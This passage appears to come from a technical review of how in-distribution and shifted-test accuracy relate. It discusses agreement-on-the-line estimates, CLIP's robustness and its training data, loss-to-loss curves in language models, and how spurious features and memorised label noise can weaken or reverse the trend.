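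Random initialisation matters because it makes ε differ between classifiers. If two equally accurate mixtures had the same ε, they would be identical and would agree on every input before and after the shift. This could explain why ordinary linear models trained on CIFAR-10 pixels did not show matching lines. Penalised logistic regression and ridge regression each have a single best solution, so fully trained runs on the same data produce the same model.

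Theorem 5.1 concerns shifts that break the accuracy line. Suppose the classifier farthest from the line lies a distance D below it, with an original probit accuracy of z_bad. For some pair of classifiers, this error then contributes at least

[2Φ(m·√(z*² − z_bad²)) − 1]·D

to the deviation of their agreement. The proof pairs the bad classifier with the best one. The best classifier is nearly always right, so agreement with it is almost the same as accuracy. For m = 0.8, z* = 2 and z_bad = 1, the contribution is at least 83% of D.

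The theorem is weaker than Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter's conclusion that agreement cannot follow the line when accuracy does not. It bounds one of three terms in the deviation, and the other two, which come from the rescaling and from any change in the shape of the covariance, could cancel that term. The theorem also assumes that the collection includes the best possible classifier.

They tested this on real data by training linear classifiers on CLIP's image features and applying the 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. The linear fit had an R² of 0.99 for both accuracy and agreement under fog, contrast changes and motion blur. Under Gaussian pixel noise, R² was 0.93 for accuracy and 0.78 for agreement. The corruptions where agreement fit a line least well had feature variance concentrated in fewer directions, as the theory predicts. They also tended to be the largest shifts, so this test can't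 separate the two possible causes.

### Where agreement misleads

Shared starting weights are a practical problem for foundation models, large networks that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt with a little extra training. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024) adapted many copies of the same pretrained model, varying one source of randomness at a time. They then used agreement to estimate shifted performance. The average errors, as a percentage of the true value, were:

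| What differed between copies | CIFAR-10-C | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence inference (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the last layer | 14.6% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the training data | 37.0% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Random tenth of the training data | 35.9% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

The lines matched reliably only when the copies had different random starting weights. When the copies differed instead in the order or choice of training data, the agreement line moved towards the diagonal, as it would if the shift did little harm. The Gaussian theory suggests that this happens because copies with the same starting weights remain too similar after light training. Networks trained from scratch for up to 200 passes through CIFAR-10 showed matching lines whichever source of randomness varied, presumably because long training takes them far from their starting weights.

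How closely agreement follows a straight line is only a rough guide to how reliable the resulting accuracy estimates are. For CLIP classifiers under one kind of blur on CIFAR-100-C, agreement had an R² of 0.93, but the estimates were off by about 65%. On Camelyon17, R² was lower, at 0.59, but the errors were only 6% to 10%. Saxena and colleagues recommend using other signals alongside agreement. They also found only a weak trend among checkpoints of a language model tested without any adaptation.

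In experiments by Kim, Sun and colleagues, the adaptation methods that restored the accuracy line also restored the agreement line. On Camelyon17, R² for agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.97. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian pixel noise, the average error of the estimates fell from 12.0 to 2.3 percentage points.

*ODP-Bench* compared ten methods of predicting performance on unlabeled shifted data, including the agreement method, across 29 datasets. Most did well on artificial corruptions, but the methods generally failed on natural shifts.

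Using agreement directly as a sign of correctness is riskier still, because it omits the comparison with the original test set, and language models from different companies can be confidently wrong together, as in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*

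## Models trained on other data

Almost all the models discussed so far were trained on data from the same distribution as the original test set. Developers now often start with a model pretrained on a different, larger dataset. They may fine-tune it by continuing its training on the task's data, or use it zero-shot, with no training on the task. The theories of the linear trend allow such models to deviate from the line, but for different reasons.

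### What each theory predicts

In the Gaussian model, pretraining on data unrelated to the shift should make no difference, while data that contain even a little information about the shift direction Δ can lift a model above the line. In the simulation by Miller and colleagues with 100,000 features, a classifier's height above the line is about 16 probit units times the cosine of the angle between its weights and Δ. A cosine of 0.03 raises a classifier with 90% original accuracy from 81.5% to 91.5% on the shifted data. Tilting the weights this far barely lowers original accuracy.

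Least-squares regression gives a similar prediction for squared error. Let λᵢ and rᵢ again be the variances of the original and shifted test inputs along direction i, and let tᵢ be the variance in the data the model learned from. If the labelling rule is the same everywhere, the earlier calculation gives

shifted error/original error = (average of rᵢ/tᵢ)/(average of λᵢ/tᵢ)

The number of training examples cancels, so more data from one source moves a model along a line through the origin. Changing the source changes the slope. In the earlier example, 100 features originally have variance 2 and 200 have variance 1/2, and the shift makes every variance 1. Training on the original distribution gives a slope of 1.5. Training on a third source, where the two groups have variances 1.5 and 0.75, gives a slope of 1.25. Training on a source where every variance is 1 gives a slope of 1, the diagonal.

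The difficulty model assumes that the same examples are hard for all models, whatever data they were trained on. The order of difficulty may differ for models trained on data from another source. If those models share an order, each test set has an average difficulty specific to that group, and the group's accuracies form their own line.

Mania and Sra describe two ways a new model can depart from the linear trend. It may be right on examples that earlier models get wrong, which breaks the assumption that models make similar errors. It may also be right on groups of examples that are much more common after the shift, so that the two distributions no longer count as close once the set of models includes it. They expect the second case when a model's training data differ from those of earlier models.

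### Fine-tuned and zero-shot models

Miller and colleagues compared networks trained only on the task with networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The fine-tuned networks were more accurate on both the original and shifted test sets in all three tasks for which the paper plots results. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets and the satellite images, they stayed on the same line as the other networks. On the wildlife photographs, they followed a different line, which also seemed to depend on the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

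Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet could help a network with photographs from new camera positions because it shows objects from many viewpoints, but would help less with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above. This explanation fits the condition that pretraining must carry information about the shift, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it.

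Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet networks zero-shot on CIFAR-10 images, allowing only answers that correspond to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. These networks formed a separate line from the models trained on CIFAR-10, closer to the diagonal but still below it. Because these networks had trained on neither test distribution, Miller and colleagues attribute part of the usual drop to a bias from training on CIFAR-10 and the rest to the new images being harder for current methods. Two zero-shot CLIP models lay between the two lines, so a model's position does not depend only on whether it trained on CIFAR-10.

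Models trained with intermediate methods, such as training only a final linear layer on CLIP's features, were generally closer to the ordinary line than zero-shot models were. Training on the task may therefore move a model closer to the line even when its features were learned from other data.

### CLIP and the ImageNet line

CLIP was the first clear exception to the linear trend on ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt ImageNet test set. It learned from 400 million captioned images and classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported that zero-shot versions shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. Their accuracy dropped about 6 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models.

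Mania and Sra guessed that CLIP could leave the line because its errors were unlike those of earlier models. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* supports this, since it found that zero-shot CLIP was one of the two models with the highest effective robustness and the highest dominance probabilities. But dissimilar errors alone don't lift a model above the line, as the version of CLIP fitted to ImageNet showed.

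*No One Representation to Rule Them All* compared models with ImageNet accuracies of 74% to 78% and found that pairs disagreed more about which images they got right as their training differed more, and most of all when their datasets differed. Combining the predictions of a ResNet-50 with 76.5% accuracy and ALIGN, a CLIP-like model with 75.5%, gave 83.4% accuracy. A combination is rarely right when both models are wrong, so ALIGN must be right on roughly 7% of images that the ResNet-50 misses, and the ResNet-50 on roughly 8% that ALIGN misses. Under the main closeness limits that Mania and Sra measured on ImageNet, groups of images this large would allow a shift to move the two models' accuracies about 5 points apart.

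The differences also depended on the subject of the image. CLIP did better on classes of man-made objects and the ResNet-50 on classes from nature, whereas networks that differed only in architecture showed no such pattern. This is direct evidence that the ranking of examples by difficulty can change with the source of the training data. A shift towards man-made objects would raise CLIP's accuracy relative to the ResNet-50's even if every image stayed as hard as before for each model.

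CLIP differed from earlier models in more than its data. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of captions in training, the written prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which teaches a model to match related pairs.

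To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They then trained one network on the images with captions and another on the same images with class labels. Both followed roughly the same trend, and both were far less robust than CLIP. The captioned model reached only 31.5% ImageNet accuracy, which makes this comparison less convincing by itself. But a CLIP-style model trained on all of ImageNet, with captions made from the class names, reached 76.6%, and its robustness was still like that of an ordinary classifier.

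The reverse experiment kept the web images and removed nearly all the language. Fang and colleagues took a network pretrained on only the images in YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. They fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name, using that name as the label. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

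Other contrastive methods gave little or no robustness when trained on ImageNet. Changing the prompts had no more effect than mixing in random guesses. Training set size was already an unlikely cause, since changing it only moves models along the line. That left the training distribution as the main cause.

Later comparisons mostly agree. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) finds that CLIP models pretrained on any of six web collections are robust to ImageNet shifts, while those trained on ImageNet images with captions are not. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion images from the LAION web collection follow one trend, and models trained on OpenAI's data follow another.

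But no source is best for every shift. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) compared six sources and found the same line for all of them on ImageNet-V2, but different lines elsewhere. Shutterstock images gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit images gave the highest effective robustness on household objects in unusual poses. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) filtered LAION by visual style. The filtering changed CLIP's effective robustness on sketches and artistic renditions but hardly changed it on natural photographs. Both results fit the idea that pretraining helps with a particular shift when the data contain something relevant to it, and neither is evidence that diverse data protect against shifts in general.

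### Which test set is in-distribution?

A CLIP model is trained on a different distribution from the one the ImageNet test set was drawn from. A plot of its accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on ImageNet therefore involves two out-of-distribution test sets. For a model trained on ImageNet, only the shifted test set is out of distribution.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* shows how the choice of original test set affects a comparison between models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC-15M. When ImageNet-V2 accuracy is plotted against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models generally lie above the ImageNet models. When it is plotted against accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC, the order is mostly reversed.

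The difficulty model can produce this reversal if models have two skills. Suppose that the probit accuracy on every test set is a weighted sum of both skills plus a constant. If two in-distribution sets need the skills in different proportions, accuracies z₁ and z₂ on those sets determine both skills, and the shifted accuracy must be

z′ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b

All the models then lie on one plane in three dimensions, even if those from each training source form a separate line in the usual plot. For example, suppose w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, b = −0.4, and each group scores 0.2 probit units higher on its own test set than on the other group's. Among models with 70% ImageNet accuracy, the ImageNet group scores 51% after the shift and the YFCC group 59%. These two figures are reversed among models with 70% YFCC accuracy.

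The study fitted such a plane on logit axes. For 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or mixtures of the two, the fits were:

| Shifted test set | R², ImageNet accuracy only | R², ImageNet and LAION accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| Household objects in unusual poses | 0.849 | 0.906 |
| Artistic renditions | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| Sketches | 0.281 | 0.937 |

Adding a second predictor cannot lower R² on the models used for the fit, but the last two gains are far too large for that to explain them. The average effective robustness of the LAION models fell from 6.0 points to zero. Some downloaded models not used in the fit also moved much closer to the plane, though on artistic renditions the LAION-trained ones were still 7.5 points above it.

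The study concludes that zero-shot CLIP models have no real advantage in effective robustness. This conclusion depends on what one holds constant. If LAION contains many drawings, accuracy on a LAION test set partly measures skill with drawings, so correcting for it removes some of the benefit a user would see on sketches. The plane does show that the benefit can be predicted from the training source. Fitting a plane also requires knowing that source, which is often impossible for commercial models.

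Models trained on web-scale data may also have already seen the kinds of images in a shifted test set. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, note that web collections already contain the blur, noise and compression of the standard corrupted ImageNet images. They built a test set with six artificial distortions, such as mosaics made of other pictures. They compared image features to measure its distance from LAION, which was about 70, compared with 40 for the standard corruptions. Across 58 models, accuracy had levelled off on the standard corruptions but still varied widely on the new ones.

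A distortion can destroy information as well as make an image less familiar, so the greater difficulty of the new images does not prove that they are less familiar. The feature distances are better evidence, although they come from a CLIP network and may reflect which features that network captures. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, likewise warns that foundation models in general may look robust because a benchmark resembles their pretraining data.

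This ambiguity affects the theorems differently. The Gaussian theorem requires independence from Δ, which is doubtful if the training data include examples like the shifted ones and can't be checked if the data are secret. The random-feature and ridge theorems assume that the training data and the original test set have the same covariance. For a web-trained model the two covariances differ, so the slope depends on three distributions, as in the least-squares formula above. The argument from similar errors doesn't depend on where the training data came from, but it applies only if web-trained models still make errors similar to those of the other models.

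### Losses in language models

The clearest recent evidence that training data set the line comes from language models. Their loss measures how little probability a model gives to the correct text, so lower is better. *LLMs on the Line* compares losses on general text with losses on the correct answers to test questions, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved stages of training). It fits the relation

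L_y = K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where L_x and L_y are the losses on two datasets, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on that source could reach, and K and κ are fitted numbers. Subtracting the lowest losses and taking logarithms turns this curve into a straight line with slope κ.

The team changed one part of the training at a time and checked whether the curve moved. Model size, context length, learning rate and weight decay had almost no effect, and the way of splitting text into tokens had a small one. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which works quite differently, also changed little. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. The table shows models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training:

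| Training text | Architecture | General text, average loss | Test questions, average loss | MMLU (exam questions) | PIQA (everyday physics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.94 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.96 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 3.73 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 3.76 |

All four models have nearly the same loss on general text. On the test questions, changing the architecture changes the average loss by at most 0.16, while changing the training text changes it by 0.74 to 0.87. Most of the effect of the training text comes from MMLU, one of the five tests in the average. On PIQA, the models trained on C4, a general web collection, do slightly better than those trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. As with the sources for CLIP, how much a training set helps depends on how well it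 matches the test.

These relations are between losses, and they don't guarantee a linear relation between accuracies. Mamba's accuracy on one set of science questions never rose above chance, yet its loss there still followed the curve. The formula also fits less well early in training, when losses are high. Some published models did not fall on the curves for their training text, possibly because they use the same weights in their input and output layers.

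Researchers already build on the result. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) assume that models pretrained on the same data to equal loss have equal capabilities. This lets them compare transformer designs by loss, using models of 4 to 268 million parameters. They limit the method to experiments with fixed data, and expect comparisons between datasets to require other techniques. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applies the same kind of power law to heart recordings, to test whether in-distribution loss predicts shifted loss there too.

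None of the theorems about linear or random-feature models covers these networks. The least-squares formula is broadly similar, in that the source of the data determines the relation and the amount of data moves a model along it, but it can't explain why Mamba and Llama share a curve. *LLMs on the Line* suggests that the two architectures may learn very similar internal representations from the same text, but leaves the question open.

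## Noise, irrelevant features and shortcuts: when the trend weakens or reverses

Changing the source of the training data can move a model onto a different line. The trend can also weaken or reverse among models trained on the same data if they use different features. Spurious features create this risk because their correlation with the label in the training distribution disappears or reverses after the shift.

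### One reliable feature and one spurious one

Take two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and two features with independent Gaussian noise. Each feature has mean y and variance 1. The shift flips the second feature, so that its mean becomes −y, and leaves the first alone. By the earlier formula for linear classifiers, a classifier with weights (1, t) has the probit accuracies

original: z = (1 + t)/√(1 + t²)

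shifted: z′ = (1 − t)/√(1 + t²)

| Weight t on the spurious feature | Original accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 88.7% | 76.7% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.75 | 91.9% | 57.9% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% |

Original accuracy is highest when t = 1, so training pushes t towards 1 and the trend slopes downward. Between t = 0.5 and t = 1, original accuracy rises by only 1 point while shifted accuracy falls by 17, so these models would form a nearly vertical line on a scatter plot.

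Now suppose that every model has the same t, and that the models differ only in how much random error their weights contain. This error falls on other features, which have variance 1, carry no information about the label and don't change in the shift. If the random weights have total length c, both denominators become √(1 + t² + c²), and dividing one equation by the other gives

z′ = z · (1 − t)/(1 + t)

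This is a rising line for any t below 1. With t = 0.5, its slope is 1/3. A model without random error then drops from 91.0% before the shift to 67.3% after it, and a model with c = 1 drops from 84.1% to 63.1%.

The data and the shift are the same in both cases, but the trend falls in one and rises in the other because its direction depends on what varies between the models. The trend can therefore rise even if every model relies on a harmful shortcut, as long as they all rely on it to the same degree.

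In this example, the spurious feature improves original accuracy, but classifiers can also pick up spurious features that they don't need. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on easy tasks where one would expect them to succeed. They traced the failures to geometric and statistical skews that spurious correlations cause in the training data.

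### Memorising wrong labels

Random error in the weights did not weaken the trend in the earlier analysis because the shift left the irrelevant features unchanged. Sanyal and colleagues analyse a shift that changes only those features. In their linear setting, a few signal features determine the label completely, and many nuisance features carry no information about it. The shift adds a random vector δ to the nuisance features, so a classifier that ignored them would lose no accuracy.

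Suppose that a trained classifier gives weight to m nuisance features. The theorem has three conditions:

- The size of each of these weights is between τ and M.
- The average shift works against the weights, and lowers the classifier's score by at least γ times the sum of their sizes.
- Positive scores are at most C, which is no larger than τγm.

Theorem 1 then states that an input with a positive score ends up with a negative or zero score with probability at least 1 − exp(−Γ), where

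Γ = m(τγ − C/m)²/(2σ²M²)

and σ limits the random variation in each coordinate of the shift.

On average the shift lowers the score by at least τγm, and the random part of its effect has a standard deviation of at most σM√m. The score stays positive only if the random part offsets at least τγm − C, and a standard tail bound on the probability of this gives the formula. With τ = 0.1, M = 0.2, γ = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and C = 1, the theorem guarantees nothing for 40 nuisance features. For 100 features, it guarantees that at least 68% of the positive scores change sign, and for 200, at least 98%.

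Such weights do little harm before the shift because the contributions of many nuisance features mostly cancel on the original data. When a shift opposes all the weights, its effects add up. In the simulation of Sanyal and colleagues, each nuisance feature has variance 0.1 and the shift moves it by 0.25 on average. For a classifier with 100 equal nuisance weights, the shift changes the score by about eight times the typical size of those features' combined random contribution.

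Label noise can lead a classifier to use nuisance features. If a training example has the wrong label, its signal features point to the other class, so the classifier can fit that label only through the accidental values of the example's nuisance features. More data brings more wrong labels to memorise, which produces more and larger nuisance weights. Proposition 3 supports this account for one case, the smallest set of weights that fits every training label exactly.

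The theorem bounds the shifted error of a single classifier. A falling trend also requires original accuracy to rise as the nuisance weights grow, and the simulation showed that this can happen. The simulation used logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty and 300 features, only one of which was a signal feature. More training data raised both accuracies when the labels were correct, but when 20% of the labels were flipped, it raised original accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy.

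However, this simulation used a worst-case shift for each classifier. The team moved the nuisance features against the signs of that classifier's weights, so every model faced a different shifted test set. When they turned the shift away from this worst direction, the trend stayed negative up to an angle of about 45 degrees and became positive as the angle approached 90. With 299 nuisance features, a random direction is typically within a few degrees of 90, so the result is consistent with the theorem of Miller and colleagues, which assumes a random shift direction.

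In the experiments on real images, all the models faced the same shift and shared a weakness caused by a spurious feature. Sanyal and colleagues chose satellite images so that the region of the world matched the type of building or site in 90% of the training data. They then added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and fine-tuned about 400 networks. Among networks that fitted every noisy training label, higher original accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. The two accuracies rose together among networks trained on clean labels and, less clearly, among those that had not fully fitted the noisy labels. With label noise but no link between region and label, the two accuracies were almost uncorrelated. In this dataset, the trend reversed only when the shortcut, the wrong labels and memorisation were all present.

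A second experiment used handwritten digits whose colour was related to the label. Colour matched the label 35% of the time in one group of training images and 70% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the shifted test set. Networks between 16 and 2,048 units wide all fitted the training labels exactly. Across these networks, accuracy on the shifted test set rose with accuracy on the original one when few labels were wrong, and fell when many were.

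The satellite experiment has far more noise than ordinary benchmarks do. The noise in ImageNet's validation labels was estimated at about 6%. Memorised noise can reverse a trend, but there is little evidence so far that it does so in datasets that nobody has corrupted on purpose.

### Falling trends in existing datasets

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for reversals without adding noise, mainly on Camelyon17, the set of cancer-tissue images. They took ten networks of the same design that the dataset's makers had trained from different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, with ten seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

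Within nearly all of the ten networks, shifted accuracy fell as original accuracy rose, but original accuracy varied so little that this decline was sometimes visible only on a magnified plot. To widen the range, Teney and colleagues trained more classifiers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushes the classifiers in each group to rely on different features. Across this wider range, shifted accuracy rose with original accuracy up to a point and then fell.

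They then showed that a study could easily miss these falling trends. When they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical streak. Fixing the length of training removed the main source of variation along each trend, and differences in overall level between the ten networks hid the remaining variation.

They also tested five other datasets, using standard training methods and recording both accuracies after every pass:

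| Dataset | Shift | Relation between original and shifted performance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of scientific preprints | different years | clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water backgrounds) | link between bird and background reversed | clear trade-off |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | worst-performing group | trade-off after fine-tuning, minimal when only the last layer is trained |
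| Yearbook portraits | different years | mostly rising, small trade-off among the best models |
| Hospital readmission records | different years | mostly rising |

This evidence varies in strength. Waterbirds is an artificial dataset designed around a reversed shortcut, and the results for both Waterbirds and CivilComments are for accuracy on the worst-performing group instead of the whole test set. The preprint abstracts are the clearest natural case besides Camelyon17.

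Teney and colleagues also prove that, in linear regression, a feature can cause a trade-off without reversing if its noise level changes enough. Suppose that the target has variance 1 and the only feature is the target plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best linear prediction is 0.8 times the feature, with a squared error of 0.2, whereas always predicting zero gives an error of 1. If the shift raises the noise to a standard deviation of 2, the first model's error grows to 2.6, while always predicting zero still gives an error of 1.

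### When a benchmark cannot reveal a shortcut

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests that models may use shortcuts even when the trend is rising, because the standard shifts leave those shortcuts working. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, uses chest X-rays as an example. In one dataset, images of collapsed lungs often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A classifier that looks for the tube may miss patients who have not yet had treatment. But if the shifted test set also consists largely of treated patients, the tube remains a good clue and the test doesn't expose the classifier's reliance on it.

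A benchmark is misspecified, in the paper's sense, if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well after the shift. The two-feature example shows how large a change this allows. Instead of flipping the spurious feature, let the shift change its mean in the positive class from 1 to some other value:

| Mean of the spurious feature after the shift | Shifted accuracy, reliable feature only | Shifted accuracy, both features equally |
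|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.8 | 84.1% | 89.8% |
| 0.4 | 84.1% | 83.9% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| −1 | 84.1% | 50.0% |

The spurious feature can lose more than half its strength before the classifier that relies on it becomes less accurate than one that does not. On a benchmark with a milder shift, the classifier that relies on the spurious feature still scores higher.

Training methods meant to avoid shortcuts seldom beat ordinary training on the usual benchmarks. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) describes how such findings have challenged the hope that causal modelling would make AI systems generalise robustly. But if the shifts in these benchmarks do not penalise shortcuts, avoiding shortcuts gives a method no advantage.

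The paper recommends building benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Stanford HAI also advises choosing benchmarks without a linear trend. The absence of a trend is only a rough guide, because small test sets and random differences between training runs can also eliminate one. A rising trend is not conclusive either. When all the models in the two-feature example had t = 0.5, they lay on a rising line even though the shift flipped the feature. Only the low slope and the large drop in accuracy would suggest that this had happened.

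A benchmark with a rising trend can also contain a harmful shift for only some of its examples. Salaudeen and colleagues searched for such examples in seven shifted test sets. Besides the chest X-rays, where the subset was three quarters of the test set, the largest subsets with a correlation below −0.3 were:

| Shifted test set | Examples in the subset | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Online comments, by demographic group | 25,000 | 47% |
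| Camelyon17, one unseen hospital | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, another unseen hospital | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs, new location | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches (PACS) | 250 | 6% |

These subsets are more than collections of hard examples. When the team instead selected the examples that models misclassified most often, the correlation was close to zero. Selecting the images least like the training images, as measured by CLIP features, often gave a positive correlation. In the X-ray subset, 39% of images show no finding, compared with 38% in the full test set, so the reversal does not come from selecting mainly one class.

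Which shortcuts are responsible is less clear. The X-ray subset contains a higher proportion of patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs (68% against 61%). In the wildlife subset, bobcats tend to be partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the remaining images show them centred and in daylight. Automatic descriptions of what distinguished the subsets were inconsistent. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore show that better models do worse on many examples, but they still mostly infer that spurious features are the cause. In the preprint, they write that the rising trend is "often" an artifact of aggregation; in the conference version, they write more cautiously that it "can be" one.

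### Are reversals rare?

A large 2022 study by Florian Wenzel and colleagues is the main evidence that they are. The team fine-tuned pretrained networks on many datasets and found no falling trend. Teney and colleagues quote the team as writing, "We did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness".

Teney and colleagues reply that such studies compare different architectures, which often learn similar solutions, and leave out the models that would reveal a trade-off. Selecting models by original accuracy excludes even more of these models. In the two-feature example, a researcher who kept only classifiers with at least 91% original accuracy would find none above about 67% on the shifted data, although 84% is possible. They also cite a real benchmark study that reported no correlation after tuning every method to between 98% and 99% original accuracy.

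One can challenge this objection, because the clearest falling trends on Camelyon17 come from classifiers trained with an unusual penalty. The conjecture of Miller and colleagues does not cover these classifiers, since it concerns models trained by minimising average loss. The reversal also appeared among the ordinary classifiers, but over a much narrower range of accuracies. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common reversals are.

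The results of Salaudeen and colleagues may also depend on which examples and models they chose. Outliers do not explain the results, since rank correlations showed the same pattern. When the team selected the X-ray subset using some architecture families and tested it on others, the reversal changed in strength but remained. Among vision-language models used without further training, however, accuracy on the selected examples generally rose with original accuracy, with correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on five datasets. The team warns against interpreting this as robustness, because these models either had not trained on the original data or might already have seen both test sets.

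A more basic objection is that a correlation that helps on the shifted data as a whole isn't spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues answer that it can still harm particular groups, such as patients with a certain condition, while the average improves. Both points can hold, because the first concerns a model's overall accuracy and the second concerns its effect on the people in each group. The available studies suggest that clear reversals of the trend are uncommon for whole test sets and ordinary training. Reversals matter most when choosing among highly accurate models, because a small gain in original accuracy may then come from a shortcut.

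### The scatter on Camelyon17

Camelyon17 is the best-known natural shift where accuracies on the two test sets don't follow a clear line. The images come from several hospitals, which differ in how they stain and scan tissue. Among the networks and random-feature models that Miller and colleagues trained from scratch, those with 95% accuracy on the original test set had accuracies from about chance to 95% on images from the new hospital.

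The two-feature model can reproduce this range. Suppose each feature has mean 1.64 instead of 1, and the shift removes the spurious feature's link to the label without reversing it. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature and one that uses only the spurious feature then both score 95% on the original test set, but on the shifted set the first scores 95% and the second scores 50%.

Random variation between training runs is a simpler explanation. All the images from one hospital share its staining, so a network that misclassifies one image will tend to misclassify others. If correctness on any two images had a correlation of 0.1 across training runs, then at an average accuracy of 80%, the accuracy of a single run would vary by about 13 points, however large the test set. Miller and colleagues name the similarity of images from the same slide or hospital as a possible cause. But averaging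 ten independent runs should reduce such variation to about 4 points, and they still found high variability after averaging. Differences between kinds of model must therefore contribute too.

Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation, so a lack of general visual features is probably not the cause. Strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, greatly reduced the variation in shifted accuracy but did not eliminate it, possibly because it makes networks less sensitive to differences in staining and scanning.

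The adaptation experiments of Kim, Sun and colleagues support the same conclusion and are the strongest evidence about the cause. Adjusting trained networks to unlabelled images from the new hospital removed almost all of the scatter. This suggests that networks with equal accuracy on the original test set respond very differently to the new hospital's staining and scanning, and that the adjustment removes most of this difference.

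Shortcuts may be part of the same explanation, if networks differ in how much they rely on features that staining affects. The falling trends that Teney and colleagues found and the reversed subsets that Salaudeen and colleagues found both fit this idea. Salaudeen and colleagues count Camelyon17 among the datasets with a rising trend overall, which is compatible with the scatter because they use that label for any correlation above 0.3, equivalent to an R² of only 0.09. The R² of 0.26 that Baek and colleagues found on Camelyon17 is a correlation of about 0.5, which meets this standard but is far too weak to predict a model's accuracy.

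No one has yet identified the features responsible. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the tissue images lack the detailed metadata that would help explain the subsets. One could test the staining explanation more directly by digitally restaining the same tissue to match each hospital's stains and checking which networks' predictions change.
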